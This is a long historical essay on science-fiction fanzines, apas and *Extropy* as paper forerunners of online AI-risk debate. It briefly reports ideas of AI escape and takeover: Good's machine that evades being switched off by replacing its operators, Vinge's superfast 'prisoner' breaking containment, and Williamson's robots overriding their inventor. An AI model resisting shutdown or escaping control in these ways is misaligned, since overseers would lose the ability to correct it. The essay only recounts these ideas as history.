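# Fanzines, Newsletters and the Journal Extropy: Print Forerunners of the Online AI Risk Community

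## What the print networks are being compared with

Before most of them had internet access, people who speculated about the far future as a hobby argued on paper. They typed and duplicated small magazines, mailed them to subscribers and friends, and waited for letters in reply. They discussed space colonies, freezing the dead, and machine risk, which is the possibility that machines able to act and reason for themselves harm or displace humanity. Amateur argument about machine risk has since moved online, first to mailing lists (email addresses that forward each message to every subscriber) and then to blogs. Email was faster and cheaper than print, but that may be only part of the reason the argument grew online. Print may have been too slow and expensive to sustain an argument about machine risk, or its writers may have lacked something other than speed.

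The online community began with the Extropians mailing list, which the circle around the journal *Extropy* opened in 1991. According to Muehlhauser's *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012), its early participants included the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager. In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute to work on AI risk. Around the same time he started a second list, SL4, short for "Shock Level 4", his label for the most startling ideas about future technology. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a memoir by a subscriber to both lists, describes a long dispute on SL4 over whether a machine with general intelligence would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous. The memoirist eventually agreed, but some others never did. Muehlhauser's history is an insider's account, written while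 he was running the Singularity Institute, and he apologises in it for giving Yudkowsky more room than anyone else.

From November 2006 much of the discussion moved to Overcoming Bias, a blog on which Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote, and from 2009 to LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded. Late in 2008 the two men debated in a series of posts on Overcoming Bias whether an AI could improve its own abilities so quickly that it would take over the world within weeks or even hours. They later collected the debate in a free ebook, whose foreword says that James Miller and Carl Shulman contributed guest posts. Haggstrom (2013) puts the book at 730 pages, including later additions. Some of the participants have kept debating for decades. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports an online debate about AI futures between Yudkowsky and three other veterans of the Extropians list. *Epistemic Norms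 for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), summarising a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, describes the community as a close-knit network that has its own jargon and relies heavily on trust and reputation, and whose members risk coming to think alike.

### The argument in print before 1990

The worry that machines will take over is older than the computer. Muehlhauser's companion timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), starts in 1863 with Samuel Butler, who thought machines would come to rule the world and wanted people to destroy them first. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that at some stage we should expect machines to take control. But the online community inherited its version from I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war and who described how machines could come to take control.

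In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good inferred that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

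The risk from machines depends on whether that condition holds, and Good gave it only half a sentence. The condition is also close to circular, since people would need an obedient machine before it could tell them how to keep it obedient. Good was hardly an alarmist in 1965. His paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. He found it curious that so few people outside science fiction had made his point. Academic print was also slow. According to Good's own note on the paper, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, it grew out of talks in October 1962 and January 1963, and he wrote a first draft in April 1963 and an amended one in May 1964.

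The weak point in Good's argument is the claim that there would be an "explosion". Suppose, to take invented figures, that each redesign makes a machine 10 per cent better at designing machines. Its ability then doubles about every seven redesigns, without limit. But if the first redesign brings 10 per cent, the second 5, the third 2.5, and so on, because the easy improvements go first, the machine never becomes more than about 21 per cent better than it was at the start. Good's premises fit both cases. To get an explosion, he needed a further premise about how hard each improvement is compared with the last and how long each takes. Hanson and Yudkowsky were still debating this in 2008, with Hanson expecting a slower and more gradual process.

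Good returned to the danger in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), where he proposed an association to deal with it and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. He also considered the suggestion that the operators could simply switch off the power, and answered that the machine could recommend who its operators should be, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. According to Muehlhauser, nobody founded such an association until the Extropy Institute in 1991 or the Singularity Institute in 2000. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec granted that intelligent machines threaten our existence, but argued for going ahead anyway, because a culture has to keep growing in competence to survive the plagues and asteroids that will come sooner or later. A determined reader with a good library could thus have put together most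 of a debate before 1990, though the arguments were in publications with quite different readers.

The word "singularity" appeared in print in January 1983, in a short opinion piece for the popular science magazine *Omni* by Vernor Vinge, a novelist who also taught computer science. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls the piece his first published attempt at the subject. He used the word for a predicted point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future impossible to foresee. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* reprints the passage, in which Vinge compared the transition to the centre of a black hole and treated it partly as a problem for novelists. He wrote that a novelist who wanted an intelligible world more than a century ahead had to put a nuclear war in between.

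A decade later Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quoted Good's argument and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He also rejected the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to confine superhuman machines and examine their results in safety. He asked the reader to imagine being a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers, and so gets a year of thought for every half minute of their time. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner could find a way out within a few such years.

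The singularity and machine risk are separate claims, though they often appear together. Many readers of *Extropy* believed that greater-than-human intelligence would make the future unforeseeable, and looked forward to it. A person can also fear a disaster caused by machines without believing in a singularity, since such a disaster could be quite foreseeable.

Discussions in the 1980s often mixed AI with uploading and nanotechnology, which makes them harder to sort. Uploading means copying a person's mind into a computer, where it might run faster than a brain does. Nanotechnology, as Drexler used the word, means building machines and goods atom by atom. Writers connected both to AI because a sped-up upload would be a kind of superhuman intelligence, and atom-by-atom manufacturing promised far more powerful computers, which might lead to AI. A microscopic device that copies itself without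 limit could be a catastrophe, but it falls outside the definition of machine risk unless it also reasons for itself.

### Five tests of a sustained argument

A sustained argument is an exchange in which someone answers a claim, the claimant replies, others join, and newcomers can find the record. Each part of this definition is a test, and an invented exchange of letters in a 1980 newsletter can illustrate them all.

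The first test is whether there is a claim precise enough to dispute. If a reader called Ruth writes that computers will get out of hand one day, other readers can do little more than agree or disagree. If she writes that a machine able to do its designers' job will escape its owners' control within a year, because it will produce designs faster than they can check them, others can dispute both the timing and the reason.

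*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) explains that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that they rarely examined any one topic. In 1998, Hanson invited 34 people to criticise Vinge's version in particular. Thirteen did, Vinge responded, and a two-week open discussion followed by email. Replies came fast, and in the selection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hanson answers the programmer Hal Finney after three hours. Even so, Hanson complained four days later that "no one view is subject to enough critical analysis to really make progress". In a message that Hanson (1998) quoted the same day, Yudkowsky blamed Vinge's statements, which he thought were too abstract to check until somebody turned them into a specific model with "challengeable assumptions".

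The second requirement is a published reply. Suppose Paul writes in the next issue that the owners can refuse to build any design they have not checked. If he had told Ruth this at a party instead, she might have changed her mind, but the other subscribers would still have had only her letter. A lack of published replies is also hard to interpret, since it can mean agreement or boredom. Each published reply to an earlier published piece counts as one turn.

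The first author then has to answer, because two opposed letters leave a reader guessing whether the objection succeeded, and only Ruth can say which parts of her claim she will defend and which she will give up. She might reply that a rival firm which skips the checking will sell its machine first. Her argument would then rest on competition between firms, which she left out of her first letter, so Paul's objection would have improved it. Even a disappointing answer can help a critic establish something he could not have established without it. In 1998 Vinge told his critics that he started from two claims, that people would plausibly create superhuman intelligence if technical progress continued for another few years, and that the progress it brought would be harder to understand than past advances. After Vinge restated these claims, Hanson gave up on his focused debate and concluded that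 by "singularity" Vinge meant little more than that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

The fourth test requires a third person to join the discussion. Two correspondents can share a blind spot for years, and their exchange ends when either loses interest. Suppose Mei, an aircraft inspector, points out that airlines do not fly uncertified planes even where it would save them money, and asks whether governments could certify machines in the same way. Neither Ruth nor Paul had considered a role for government. Mei's letter meets the test only if it engages with what they wrote rather than starting a new subject.

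The last test is whether a newcomer can find a record of the discussion. Suppose that five years later a student sends in Ruth's original claim, believing it to be new. If the newsletter sells back issues and has an index, somebody can direct him to the four letters and he can start from Mei's question. If the only copies are in Paul's garage, the student will depend on Paul still subscribing and writing out his old objection again. Even a record that survives can be hard to find. In 2012 the programmer Wei Dai noticed that a website holding old Extropians messages blocked search engines from indexing it, which kept the messages out of Google, and he made a searchable copy, as he noted in a comment on Muehlhauser's timeline.

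These tests measure whether an argument continued and built on itself. An exchange could pass all five and still end in error. The tests exclude speed by design, so a reply that took three months to appear counts as much as one that took three hours. A slow medium can therefore pass, and if one fails, delay can be examined as a possible cause.

### The six cases

Science-fiction fanzines, which date from 1930, are the oldest of the networks. They are amateur magazines made by and for enthusiasts, usually at a loss. Their readers liked stories about thinking machines and regularly answered one another in letter columns. Amateur press associations, which science-fiction fans took up in 1937, are closed groups whose members each print copies of their own pages for an editor to bundle and mail to everyone in the group. They are included here because every reader was also expected to write, and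 because they were closer to a mailing list than any other print medium.

The L5 Society campaigned for space settlements from 1975 to 1987. It had a newsletter and paying members, so we can use it to check whether a cause organized this way did better than a hobby. *Cryonics* magazine was for people interested in freezing the legally dead in the hope of reviving them later. Its readers in the 1980s had a personal stake in what future machines would be like, and in 1989 it published an exchange about autonomous machines, which makes it the most direct evidence on machine risk in print.

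*Extropy*, founded in 1988, was a journal of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. It brought AI, uploading and nanotechnology together in print just before the same circle went online. That circle started the Extropians mailing list in 1991, while the journal was still appearing. The list is the last item in the comparison because it is the closest this history comes to an experiment in which the people stay the same and the medium changes. The experiment is imperfect because the list soon drew in people who had never written for the journal, so any difference between the two could come from the newcomers as well as from the email.

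## Science-fiction fanzines and their letter columns

Science-fiction fans found one another because magazines printed their addresses. In 1926 the publisher Hugo Gernsback launched *Amazing Stories*, a science-fiction magazine with a large letter column. The magazine first printed a letter writer's address in August 1927, according to *A History of Fandom in 100 Documents*, part of the fan-written encyclopedia Fancyclopedia. Readers who disagreed with a letter could then reply through the magazine or write directly to the person who had sent it, and they did both, according to HiLobrow's *Regression Toward the Zine (2)* (2013).

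Other magazines did the same. In the February 1931 installment of *The Readers' Corner*, the letter column of Astounding Stories, Harold BegGell of New Jersey asked anyone interested in science to write to him. His letter commented on the September issue, so it took about five months to appear in print. Private letters were much quicker, but other readers couldn't see them.

The correspondents soon formed clubs. In 1928 Aubrey Clements started a Science Correspondence Club in Alabama, and two readers in Chicago, Walter Dennis and Sydney Gerson, started another. They announced the clubs in Gernsback's magazines. A third group met monthly around Oakland, California. According to the historian John Cheng, quoted on the fan news site File 770, the two clubs and some of the Californians merged late in 1929, when each club had about two dozen members. The Chicago founders wanted to spread "science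 and scientific thought among the laymen of the world". In New York the Scienceers, most of them in their middle teens, met in the Harlem home of their president, Warren Fitzgerald, who was about thirty.

The merged club published a bulletin, *The Comet*, in May 1930, and the Scienceers followed in July with *The Planet*. Fans still dispute which was the first fanzine, because the correspondence club behind *The Comet* cared more about science than about science fiction. Letters about both subjects filled much of *The Comet*, according to Fanlore's *The Comet (1930s zine)*. Its contents shifted from science towards fiction over seventeen issues, the last in 1933, according to Wikipedia's *The Comet (fanzine)*. A 1942 fan directory, which the Canadian SF Fanzine Archive credits to a Los Angeles fan named Daugherty, listed 600 people and their addresses. Newcomers could also find fanzines through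 newsstand magazines such as *Thrilling Wonder Stories*, which in 1948 had a column of fanzine reviews as well as a letter column.

### Making and posting a fanzine

The cheapest way to copy a fanzine was the hectograph, a shallow pan of firm gelatin. The editor typed or drew a page using a special ribbon, pencil or ink that left a heavy layer of dye on the paper. He laid this master sheet face down on the gelatin for a couple of minutes, and much of the dye passed into it. After removing the master, he smoothed a blank sheet onto the gelatin and peeled off a copy, repeating this with fresh sheets until the copies became too faint to read.

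Fancyclopedia's *Hekto*, which reprints explanations from fan reference works of about 1944 and 1959, gives the usual limit of a hectograph as about 50 legible copies, with a range of 20 to 100 depending on the operator's skill. UMBC Library's *Fantasy Amateur Press Association* attributes the association's original membership of 50 to this limit. Fans had founded the association in 1937. After a run, the editor had to leave the gelatin for a day or so while the remaining dye sank in, or melt it and let it set again. The fan Roger Sims recalled that he once left a pan to set in a friend's kitchen during the parents' party, and a guest mistook it for fudge and cut it into squares.

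A mimeograph printed more copies. The editor typed each page onto a stencil, a sheet of waxed paper, and the typewriter keys cut the letters through the wax. He could repair mistakes with correction fluid, as Fanlore notes. He then fixed the stencil around a drum full of ink, which turned and forced the ink through the cuts onto each sheet of paper. UMBC Library's *Printing methods* also describes a third machine, the spirit duplicator, which lost popularity as mimeographs became cheaper. With any method, the editor still had to sort the pages into sets, staple them, address the wrappers and pay the postage.

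*All Our Yesterdays* (Warner, 2019), a collection of columns about old fanzines, gives the best record of what printing a fanzine cost. In 1938, Harry Warner Jr., a 15-year-old in Hagerstown, Maryland, planned a fanzine called *Spaceways* with Jim Avery, a pen friend in Maine. Warner suggested a mimeograph, but Avery objected that one cost ten times as much as a hectograph, up to $30 for the best models, and that every page would need a new stencil at six or seven cents. They chose the hectograph, and a fungus attacked its gelatin halfway through the first issue. A Hagerstown church then bought its minister a new mimeograph, and Warner bought the old one for $5 and was still using it twenty years later.

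Good paper cost 60 cents a ream. Warner reckoned that a hundred copies of a good-sized fanzine cost about $5, including postage, at a time when he envied anyone earning $25 a week. He and Avery charged a dime a copy, or a quarter for three. They hoped to sell 50 copies of each issue, which at a dime each would just have paid for a run of a hundred. *Spaceways* eventually sold more than a hundred copies an issue, which Warner believed was a record for a fanzine that was not professionally printed. But he kept sending free copies to everyone who had ever helped him, and that list grew along with the sales.

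A teenager could therefore afford to publish, if he had the time. Warner did all the work himself and brought out thirty issues in four years, about one every seven weeks. Towards the end, tracking subscriptions and addressing wrappers took him almost as long as producing the magazine. The post could be very quick. In 1939, a special-delivery letter that a New York fan posted by six in the evening could reach someone within 50 miles by eleven, according to an account in Fanlore's *The Postal Service*. Most of the delay came from waiting for the next issue. In a fanzine like *Spaceways*, an objection could appear seven weeks after the original article at the earliest, and the author's answer seven weeks after that.

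### Paying with a letter

Few editors covered their costs from subscriptions, and many did not try. According to the SF Encyclopedia, they began exchanging fanzines with one another and sending free copies to people who contributed or wrote letters. In June 1954 two British fans, Derek Pickles and Stan Thomas, announced in their fanzine *Phantasmagoria* that readers could be sure of future issues by sending a letter of comment, a contribution or a fanzine of their own. A letter of comment was a letter about the issue, meant for print in a later one. Fancyclopedia's *The Usual* traces the custom to this notice, and fans came to call the three options "the usual". Lichtman (1988) was still offering his fanzine for $3 or "The Usual" in the year *Extropy* first appeared, and a red mark on a reader's copy meant that Lichtman might soon drop that reader.

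This arrangement encouraged a steady supply of replies, the second requirement of a sustained argument, because a reader who wanted the next issue and had no money had to respond to the last one. Editors generally preferred a reaction over cash, according to the Canadian SF Fanzine Archive. But the custom did little to keep the replies on one subject. A letter praising the cover earned a copy just as well as a careful objection did, and contributors had no particular duty to answer their critics.

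Much depended on the editor, and Warner announced in his first issue that *Spaceways* would print no controversy. He later wrote that he was 15, knew little about world affairs and did not want to deal with subjects he did not understand, though many readers assumed he wanted to end the feuds dividing fandom. The New York fans, who were the keenest on politics, protested loudly, and the future novelist Cyril Kornbluth wrote a poem about Warner that still hurt him twenty years later. Other fanzines adopted the rule, and *Spaceways* came first in most fan polls for two or three years. Warner gradually relaxed the rule for arguments about fandom, but he never accepted articles on national or international affairs. A debate about whether machines might displace humanity would not obviously have broken his rule, but an editor so wary of unfamiliar subjects was unlikely to start one.

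The novelist Justine Larbalestier has collected letters from the professional magazine *Astounding*, then the most respected in science fiction, in which readers argued about the place of women in the genre from July 1938 to September 1939. An argument could thus last more than a year in a monthly letter column, at least when it was about stories that everyone had just read.

### From stories to rockets

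Fans also turned speculation into practical work, most clearly in rocketry. Some of the Scienceers left to join an amateur rocket group, according to File 770. The best known of these groups, the American Interplanetary Society, started in New York in 1930. Its founders included David Lasser, an editor at Gernsback's *Wonder Stories*, and several of the magazine's writers. Within a few years they were building and firing rockets.

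British fans followed a similar path. *From Argentus to Zenith* (Silver, 2012) includes Mark Plummer's profile of the artist Harry Turner, who belonged to the Manchester Interplanetary Society as a teenager. In March 1937 Turner took part in the society's public demonstration of a rocket, which exploded. The police told the society to stop, and the story made the front page of the *Sunday Express*. Turner went on to draw covers for Britain's first fanzine, *Novae Terrae*, and in 1941 started his own, *Zenith*. He planned to publish it every six weeks and charged American readers the same as *Spaceways*, 10 cents a copy or 25 cents for three. The fourth issue included a story by Arthur C. Clarke, who was also a space travel enthusiast.

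Fanzines and rocket societies were also useful to each other. As printing costs rose, Warner gave a rocket society one page in every other issue of *Spaceways* in exchange for its buying a large number of copies. He thought the society second-rate and resented having no control over its page, but the money helped. The society got to reach people who already read about space travel.

Rocketry suited amateurs because a few teenagers could build a small rocket, everyone could see whether it worked, and they could fix what had failed. Nobody in 1937 could build even a small thinking machine, so anyone worried about such machines had no experiment to run and could only write about what might happen if somebody built one.

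Interest in an idea was not enough to keep a group going. *Frontier*, a fanzine of about 1940, belonged to a society that set out to investigate the edges of scientific knowledge and had 18 members by the end of that year. Warner found that by the fourth issue it was a jumble of scientific inquiry and ordinary fanzine material, including an article on how to write science fiction. He could see no sign of its original purpose by the seventh issue, which was probably the last. He took this as further proof that "fans rarely keep their mind on what they set out to do".

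### What readers made of dangerous robots

By the 1940s there were many stories about thinking machines. Isaac Asimov wrote a series about robots built to obey three laws, the first of which forbade them to injure a person or, by doing nothing, to let a person come to harm. In *With Folded Hands* (Williamson, 1947), an inventor makes machines to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. The machines interpret this so strictly that they forbid anything dangerous, including most work and sport, and operate on the brains of people whom this makes unhappy. The inventor tries to stop them and fails.

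The critic William H. Stoddard treats the story as an answer to the benevolent robots of earlier fiction, and as an example of how science-fiction writers comment on one another's work. Readers could have disputed its claim that machines may do terrible harm by carrying out a kindly instruction too well. They could have replied that sensible engineers would test the instruction on a few machines first, or keep a way of changing it. Williamson's story gave readers a reason to doubt that a machine designed to serve people would be safe, 18 years before Good placed his hopes in a docile machine.

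*Astounding* printed Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" in July 1947. FantLab's *Astounding Science Fiction, November 1947* lists a letter in that issue from the science-fiction writer P. Schuyler Miller, headed "Jack Williamson Usually Comes Up with Most Interesting Villains!" The heading is weak evidence of what Miller thought, since the editor, John W. Campbell, gave letters their titles.

Williamson's sequel began in the March 1948 issue. In that issue's letters (Astounding Science Fiction, 1948), Richard Marble of Massachusetts asked for an article on the electronic digital computer, because so little had appeared on it for the general reader, and Campbell replied that an article on calculators was on its way. Another reader argued at length that weaker patents would free large companies from worrying about individual inventors. Others ranked the stories in earlier issues, asked where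 to buy a serial as a complete book, or begged Campbell to revive a fantasy magazine. None of the letter writers warned about machines, and none linked computers or the effects of technology to Williamson's robots.

The same column carried a careful argument about mathematics. In July 1947 Roland Silver had asked readers to take a checkerboard with two opposite corners missing and cover the remaining 62 squares with rectangles two squares long. Miller offered a solution in November. In March another reader pointed out that Miller had come close but had not proved that the task was impossible. He explained that each rectangle has to cover one white square and one black, so the rectangles together would cover equal numbers of each. But the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

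He then gave a second proof. The bottom row has an odd number of squares, so an odd number of upright rectangles must stick up from it into the second row. That leaves an odd number of squares to fill in the second row, and so on up the board through seven rows. The number of upright rectangles is therefore the sum of seven odd numbers, which is odd. The same reasoning from left to right makes the number of horizontal rectangles odd too. The total would then be even, but covering 62 squares takes 31 rectangles. After finishing with Miller, he set readers a new puzzle about truth-tellers and liars.

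This exchange ran in the same three issues as Williamson's story, Miller's letter about Williamson and the start of the sequel. Each reply took four months, but the last one still identified and fixed a specific gap in the one before, so readers could carry on a precise disagreement in the column. A puzzle was easier to argue about than the future of machines, though, because a few lines of proof could settle it.

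Campbell generally invited a lighter kind of letter. The contents page of Astounding Science Fiction (1941) describes the letter column as "Concerning Purely Personal Preferences". Fans could be forceful about their preferences. The fanzine Le Zombie (1939) printed a comic account of readers cornering an editor at a convention and shouting at him about silly story titles and untrimmed page edges.

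The fanzine articles that Warner reprinted treat strange minds mainly as a problem for writers. In a 1940 essay on writing, published in the fanzine *Scienti-Snaps*, Campbell compared an over-planned story to the stiff walk of a robot. The next year Louis Russell Chauvenet surveyed science fiction's aliens for *The Fantasite*. He praised Stanley Weinbaum for seeing that an alien mind might work so differently from ours that communication would be difficult or impossible. He disliked E. E. Smith's use of races that were evil by nature, which he found too mystical, though "reasonably acceptable for the purpose of the stories". His list ranges from insects and vegetables to gases and living stars, but Warner's abridged version includes no machines.

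Chauvenet's remark about Smith comes close to the question that matters for machine risk, since he was asking why a powerful non-human mind would be hostile. But he answered it as a critic, so once the explanation was good enough for a story, he had no reason to ask whether it was true.

Fans did sometimes discuss the real future. In the first issue of *Zenith*, which Silver reprints, John Burke compared H. G. Wells's hopes for a scientific world with Aldous Huxley's pessimism about one. He thought Huxley was much more realistic, but looked for a compromise between them. Burke wrote about what a comfortable, mechanised society might do to people's minds, and the machines in that society had no goals of their own. Campbell's non-fiction in *Astounding* in 1947 dealt with atomic energy. The July issue had his note on materials for the wartime bomb project, and the November issue opened with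 his article on peaceful uses of atomic power. Atomic bombs were known to work by then, while machines that could reason for themselves existed only in fiction.

On this evidence, fans treated dangerous robots as a story idea and did not debate them as a real prospect. But the evidence comprises only nearly all the letters in one 1948 issue of *Astounding*, the heading of one letter from 1947 and some reprinted fanzine articles from 1940 and 1941. It includes no complete fanzine from the years just after "With Folded Hands". Further evidence is most likely to be found in British magazines such as *Science-Fantasy Review*, whose winter 1949 issue ran an article on Williamson by Geoffrey Giles.

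Even a thorough search would run into gaps. FANAC, an online archive of scanned fanzines, lists only the first of *The Comet*'s seventeen issues. Access was already a problem in 1951, when Warner complained that a hundred or so people would read a good fanzine and write to the editor about it, but the discussion would end there because only a tiny proportion of later fans ever saw a copy. He wanted somebody to print an annual collection of the best articles. Without one, a fan interested in dangerous robots in 1957 would have had little chance of finding out what anyone had written about them ten years before.

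## Amateur press associations

Members of an amateur press association, or apa, printed their own pages, so nobody had a fanzine editor's power to decide which letters to print and which subjects to keep out.

The idea came from hobby printers. Temple University's account of apas begins with the National Amateur Press Association of 1876. According to Fancyclopedia's *APA*, which reprints explanations from about 1944 and 1959, the hobby printers cared more about a handsome page than about interesting writing. They paid dues but did not have to publish, and those who did apparently did not have to send copies to everyone. According to the SF Encyclopedia's *FAPA*, the fans Donald Wollheim and John Michel learned of these groups from the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, who belonged to them. In 1937 Wollheim and Michel founded the Fantasy Amateur Press Association, or FAPA, the first apa for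 science-fiction fans.

### How a mailing worked

A FAPA member typed as many pages as they liked, made a copy for everyone on the roster at their own expense, and posted the copies to a volunteer called the official editor. Four times a year, the official editor mailed each member a bundle containing one copy of every fanzine. Members read the bundle and wrote their next issues in time for the following mailing. These issues often included mailing comments, which were replies to what others had published in the last bundle.

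Members received each other's fanzines in exchange for their own, so nobody paid for them. The dues went towards postage and the association's bulletin, the *Fantasy Amateur*. The system also helped discussion. The 1959 explanation in Fancyclopedia points out that all the bundles were identical, so a member who commented on a fanzine could assume that every reader had seen it.

In *Up To Now*, a history of fandom, early FAPA member Speer (1939) thought the mailings important because editors no longer had to produce something subscribers would buy. A member who could put up with complaints was free to fill an issue with "sociological declamations" or terrible fiction.

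Harry Warner, who had banned controversy from *Spaceways*, took advantage of this freedom. In the March 1943 issue of his FAPA fanzine, *Horizons*, he dismissed a call for a new social order, doubting that there was any kind people had not already tried. In September he wrote that he hoped a piece in the latest mailing would restart an old argument about labour unions. He was five years older than when he started *Spaceways*, which may explain part of the change, but he also no longer depended on subscribers.

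### Getting in and staying in

Wollheim had trouble finding members at first. Speer said that getting fans to join, pay 50 cents in dues and make 50 copies of a magazine was like pulling teeth. Wollheim padded the first mailing, in August 1937, with leftover copies of older fanzines. According to Fanlore, FAPA had 21 members at that point. More fans joined once they learned that any fan activity in the past year would qualify them, even if they had published nothing for FAPA.

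FAPA's original 50 places filled during 1938, and later applicants went on a waiting list. The list kept growing even after FAPA raised the limit to 65 in 1943, and in the 1960s the wait was more than three years. According to ZineWiki, many people gave up before they reached the front. The fanzine editor Robert Lichtman joined the list in May 1959, at the age of 16. He was a member by the time he wrote in *Psi-Phi* at the age of 20 (Lichtman, 1963).

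Members also had to publish a minimum number of pages to keep their places. File 770 reported that FAPA dropped Art Widner in 1950, ten years after he joined, over his dues and activity, but made him its first lifetime member when he was 97. The rule was fairly loose. According to Warner (1981), in *Horizons*, a long-standing member could miss six mailings, or a year and a half, and still meet it. In September 1943 he had estimated that nearly half the members published regularly, so more than half wrote only occasionally despite the requirement.

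Those who did write produced a great deal. The 100th mailing, in August 1962, was a special occasion and ran to 1,219 pages, or about 19 for each of the 65 places. Warner allowed himself up to two weeks to read a mailing thoroughly, so he would have had to read at least 87 pages a day to finish this one. A fan quoted in Fanlore's *APA* put the average mailing at 400 pages around 1988.

### Three threads from 1943

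In March 1943 Warner appealed in *Horizons* for help with his headaches, and in a line across the top of one page he asked members to pay particular attention. Norm Stanley of Rockland, Maine, replied in the summer mailing in his fanzine, *Fan-Tods* (Stanley, 1943). He knew of no certain relief for migraine, but he described a theory that small blood vessels let too much water into the tissues and so raised the pressure inside the skull. He wrote that gland extracts had helped some patients, as had a diet high in protein and low in salt, liquid and carbohydrate.

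Warner wrote his "final" comment on headaches in September. He had expected better results from such intelligent people, and thought only Widner had made a worthwhile suggestion. He reminded readers that he had already told them sleep worked. Stanley's learned words interested him, though, because Warner found that liquids helped, the reverse of what Stanley's diet would suggest. Warner closed the subject without asking Stanley to explain the difference.

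The thread was still a modest success. Warner asked a specific question, several members answered, and he told them which answers had been useful, over six months and three mailings. The custom of commenting on each fanzine in the bundle helped keep such threads going, because Stanley had to find something to write about *Horizons* and Warner about *Fan-Tods*. Neither would have had much reason to write again in a fanzine's letter column.

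A second exchange between them was less successful. Stanley had written about medieval church music, and in the summer he asked Warner whether he had put a style of chanting in the wrong century, because he could not remember what he had once heard about it. Warner replied in September that he could not answer. He had meant to read up on the subject but would not have time before the deadline. He recommended a history of music he had been reading on two-week library loans, which had more than four hundred pages on the period before Bach.

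A longer argument began when Widner's fanzine *YHOS* printed an article that presented war as a way of weeding out unfit cultures. Stanley disputed it, and in the spring of 1943 Chan Davis devoted a whole article to Stanley's comments. Stanley replied in nearly two pages of the summer *Fan-Tods*. By then the original article was at least six months old and probably nine, since the next issue of *YHOS* had gone out in the December mailing.

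Stanley conceded that he had not made some of his views clear. He had meant that people did not want war in the stage of culture they were entering, not that they ought not to want it. He thought that cultural isolation, which makes people fear and dislike the unfamiliar, lay behind the other causes of war, such as nationalism and racial intolerance. Since isolation seemed likely to disappear, he thought war would gradually disappear too. He also argued that war was a poor test of a culture, since the first American government, under the Articles of Confederation, had failed in peacetime and French culture had survived complete military defeat.

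This was a real argument, with three replies in print and an author who narrowed his claim when challenged, but it was already starting to break down. Stanley was not sure what Davis had meant by one sentence about the necessity of armed conflict, and answered a literal reading that he suspected might be wrong. He could have asked in conversation, but asking in FAPA would have delayed him by three months, so it made sense to guess. He left another point, about what the United States would be like without its civil war, for Speer to take up.

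### How comments went astray

Members organised their comments by fanzine instead of by subject. In his review of the spring mailing, Stanley wrote first about war, for several pages, then explained the origin of his fanzine's name and complimented another fanzine's cover. To follow the argument, a reader had to know which fanzines to look in and keep the earlier bundles at hand. The text was also hard to read in a few places. Stanley could hardly read one member's *Moonshine*, and urged him to buy some stencils and let another member print from them.

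Members also had less than a full quarter to write each issue. Warner worked out in September 1943 that getting an issue to the official editor, waiting for the bundle and reading it used up four or five of the thirteen weeks between mailings. A late bundle cut into the eight or nine weeks left for writing. Speer (1966), in *Synapse*, describes missing a deadline. He had taken a trip to Oklahoma and spent a weekend campaigning, then found that the post office would be closed for Armistice Day on the Friday he had planned to post his pages.

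A comment that missed one mailing could still go into the next, but by then other members had moved on. Writing in *Horizons* in February 1970, Warner told a worried reader that nothing was missing from the November bundle and that he was still working through the one before it.

Some members got round the schedule by sending fanzines out between mailings. Warner complained in 1943 that these "mess up controversies something dreadful". He wanted the official editor to send a single extra bundle within two weeks of each mailing, and suggested that members might refuse to mention fanzines sent any other way. The extra fanzines arrived sooner, but they made it less safe to assume that everyone had read the same things. In 1966 Speer had to ask another member for a copy of one he had never received.

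### Apas and online discussion

Fans often describe apas as an early form of online discussion. Fanlore compares them to a mailing list in print, and Fancyclopedia calls them a kind of social media by post. The comparison is fair for the members, since they could all reply to one another, comments drew further comments, and no editor could cut a reply. A 1992 post on a mailing list for fans of the television series *Blake's 7*, which Fanlore quotes, noted that calling someone the editor of an apa was usually just a courtesy, whereas editors of letter magazines cut material to save on copying and postage or because they objected to it. Email did not have these costs, so it removed the need to cut for space.

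For people outside it, an apa was much less like a mailing list. Adding a subscriber to a mailing list costs almost nothing, but each extra apa member meant another copy of every page, so apas limited their numbers and had little use for people who only wanted to read. Members could still send the same fanzine to outsiders, and Warner sold *Horizons* to non-members for ten cents, but those buyers got his replies without the fanzines he was replying to. People on the waiting list for SFPA, a Southern apa, made their own 200-page bundle for its 100th mailing in 1981, according to *If you seek his monument, look about you*, a history by one of SFPA's official editors.

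One apa has since moved online, which gives a rough test of how much printing on paper mattered. N'APA, the apa of the National Fantasy Fan Federation (N3F), began in 1959 and now goes out by email. N3F (2025) still asks members to contribute every other month, but also invites people who only want to read to join the email list. Because extra copies are free by email, N'APA no longer needs to keep these readers out.

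Newcomers to a paper apa had trouble finding what members had written before they joined. A new FAPA member received the next mailing and none of the earlier ones. Larry Shaw compiled an index to the first 28 mailings in 1945, and Bob Pavlat published one to the first 96 between 1972 and 1978, according to Fancyclopedia's *FAPA Book*. By the time Pavlat finished, his last entries were 17 years old. In 1962 Dick Eney collected the best of FAPA's writing in a 388-page anthology, *A Sense of FAPA*, but made only about 150 copies, according to Fancyclopedia's entry on the book. Warner prepared to write an introduction for it by leafing through old mailings in spare moments over a couple of months. Even he had to leave out the first eight, which had appeared before he joined.

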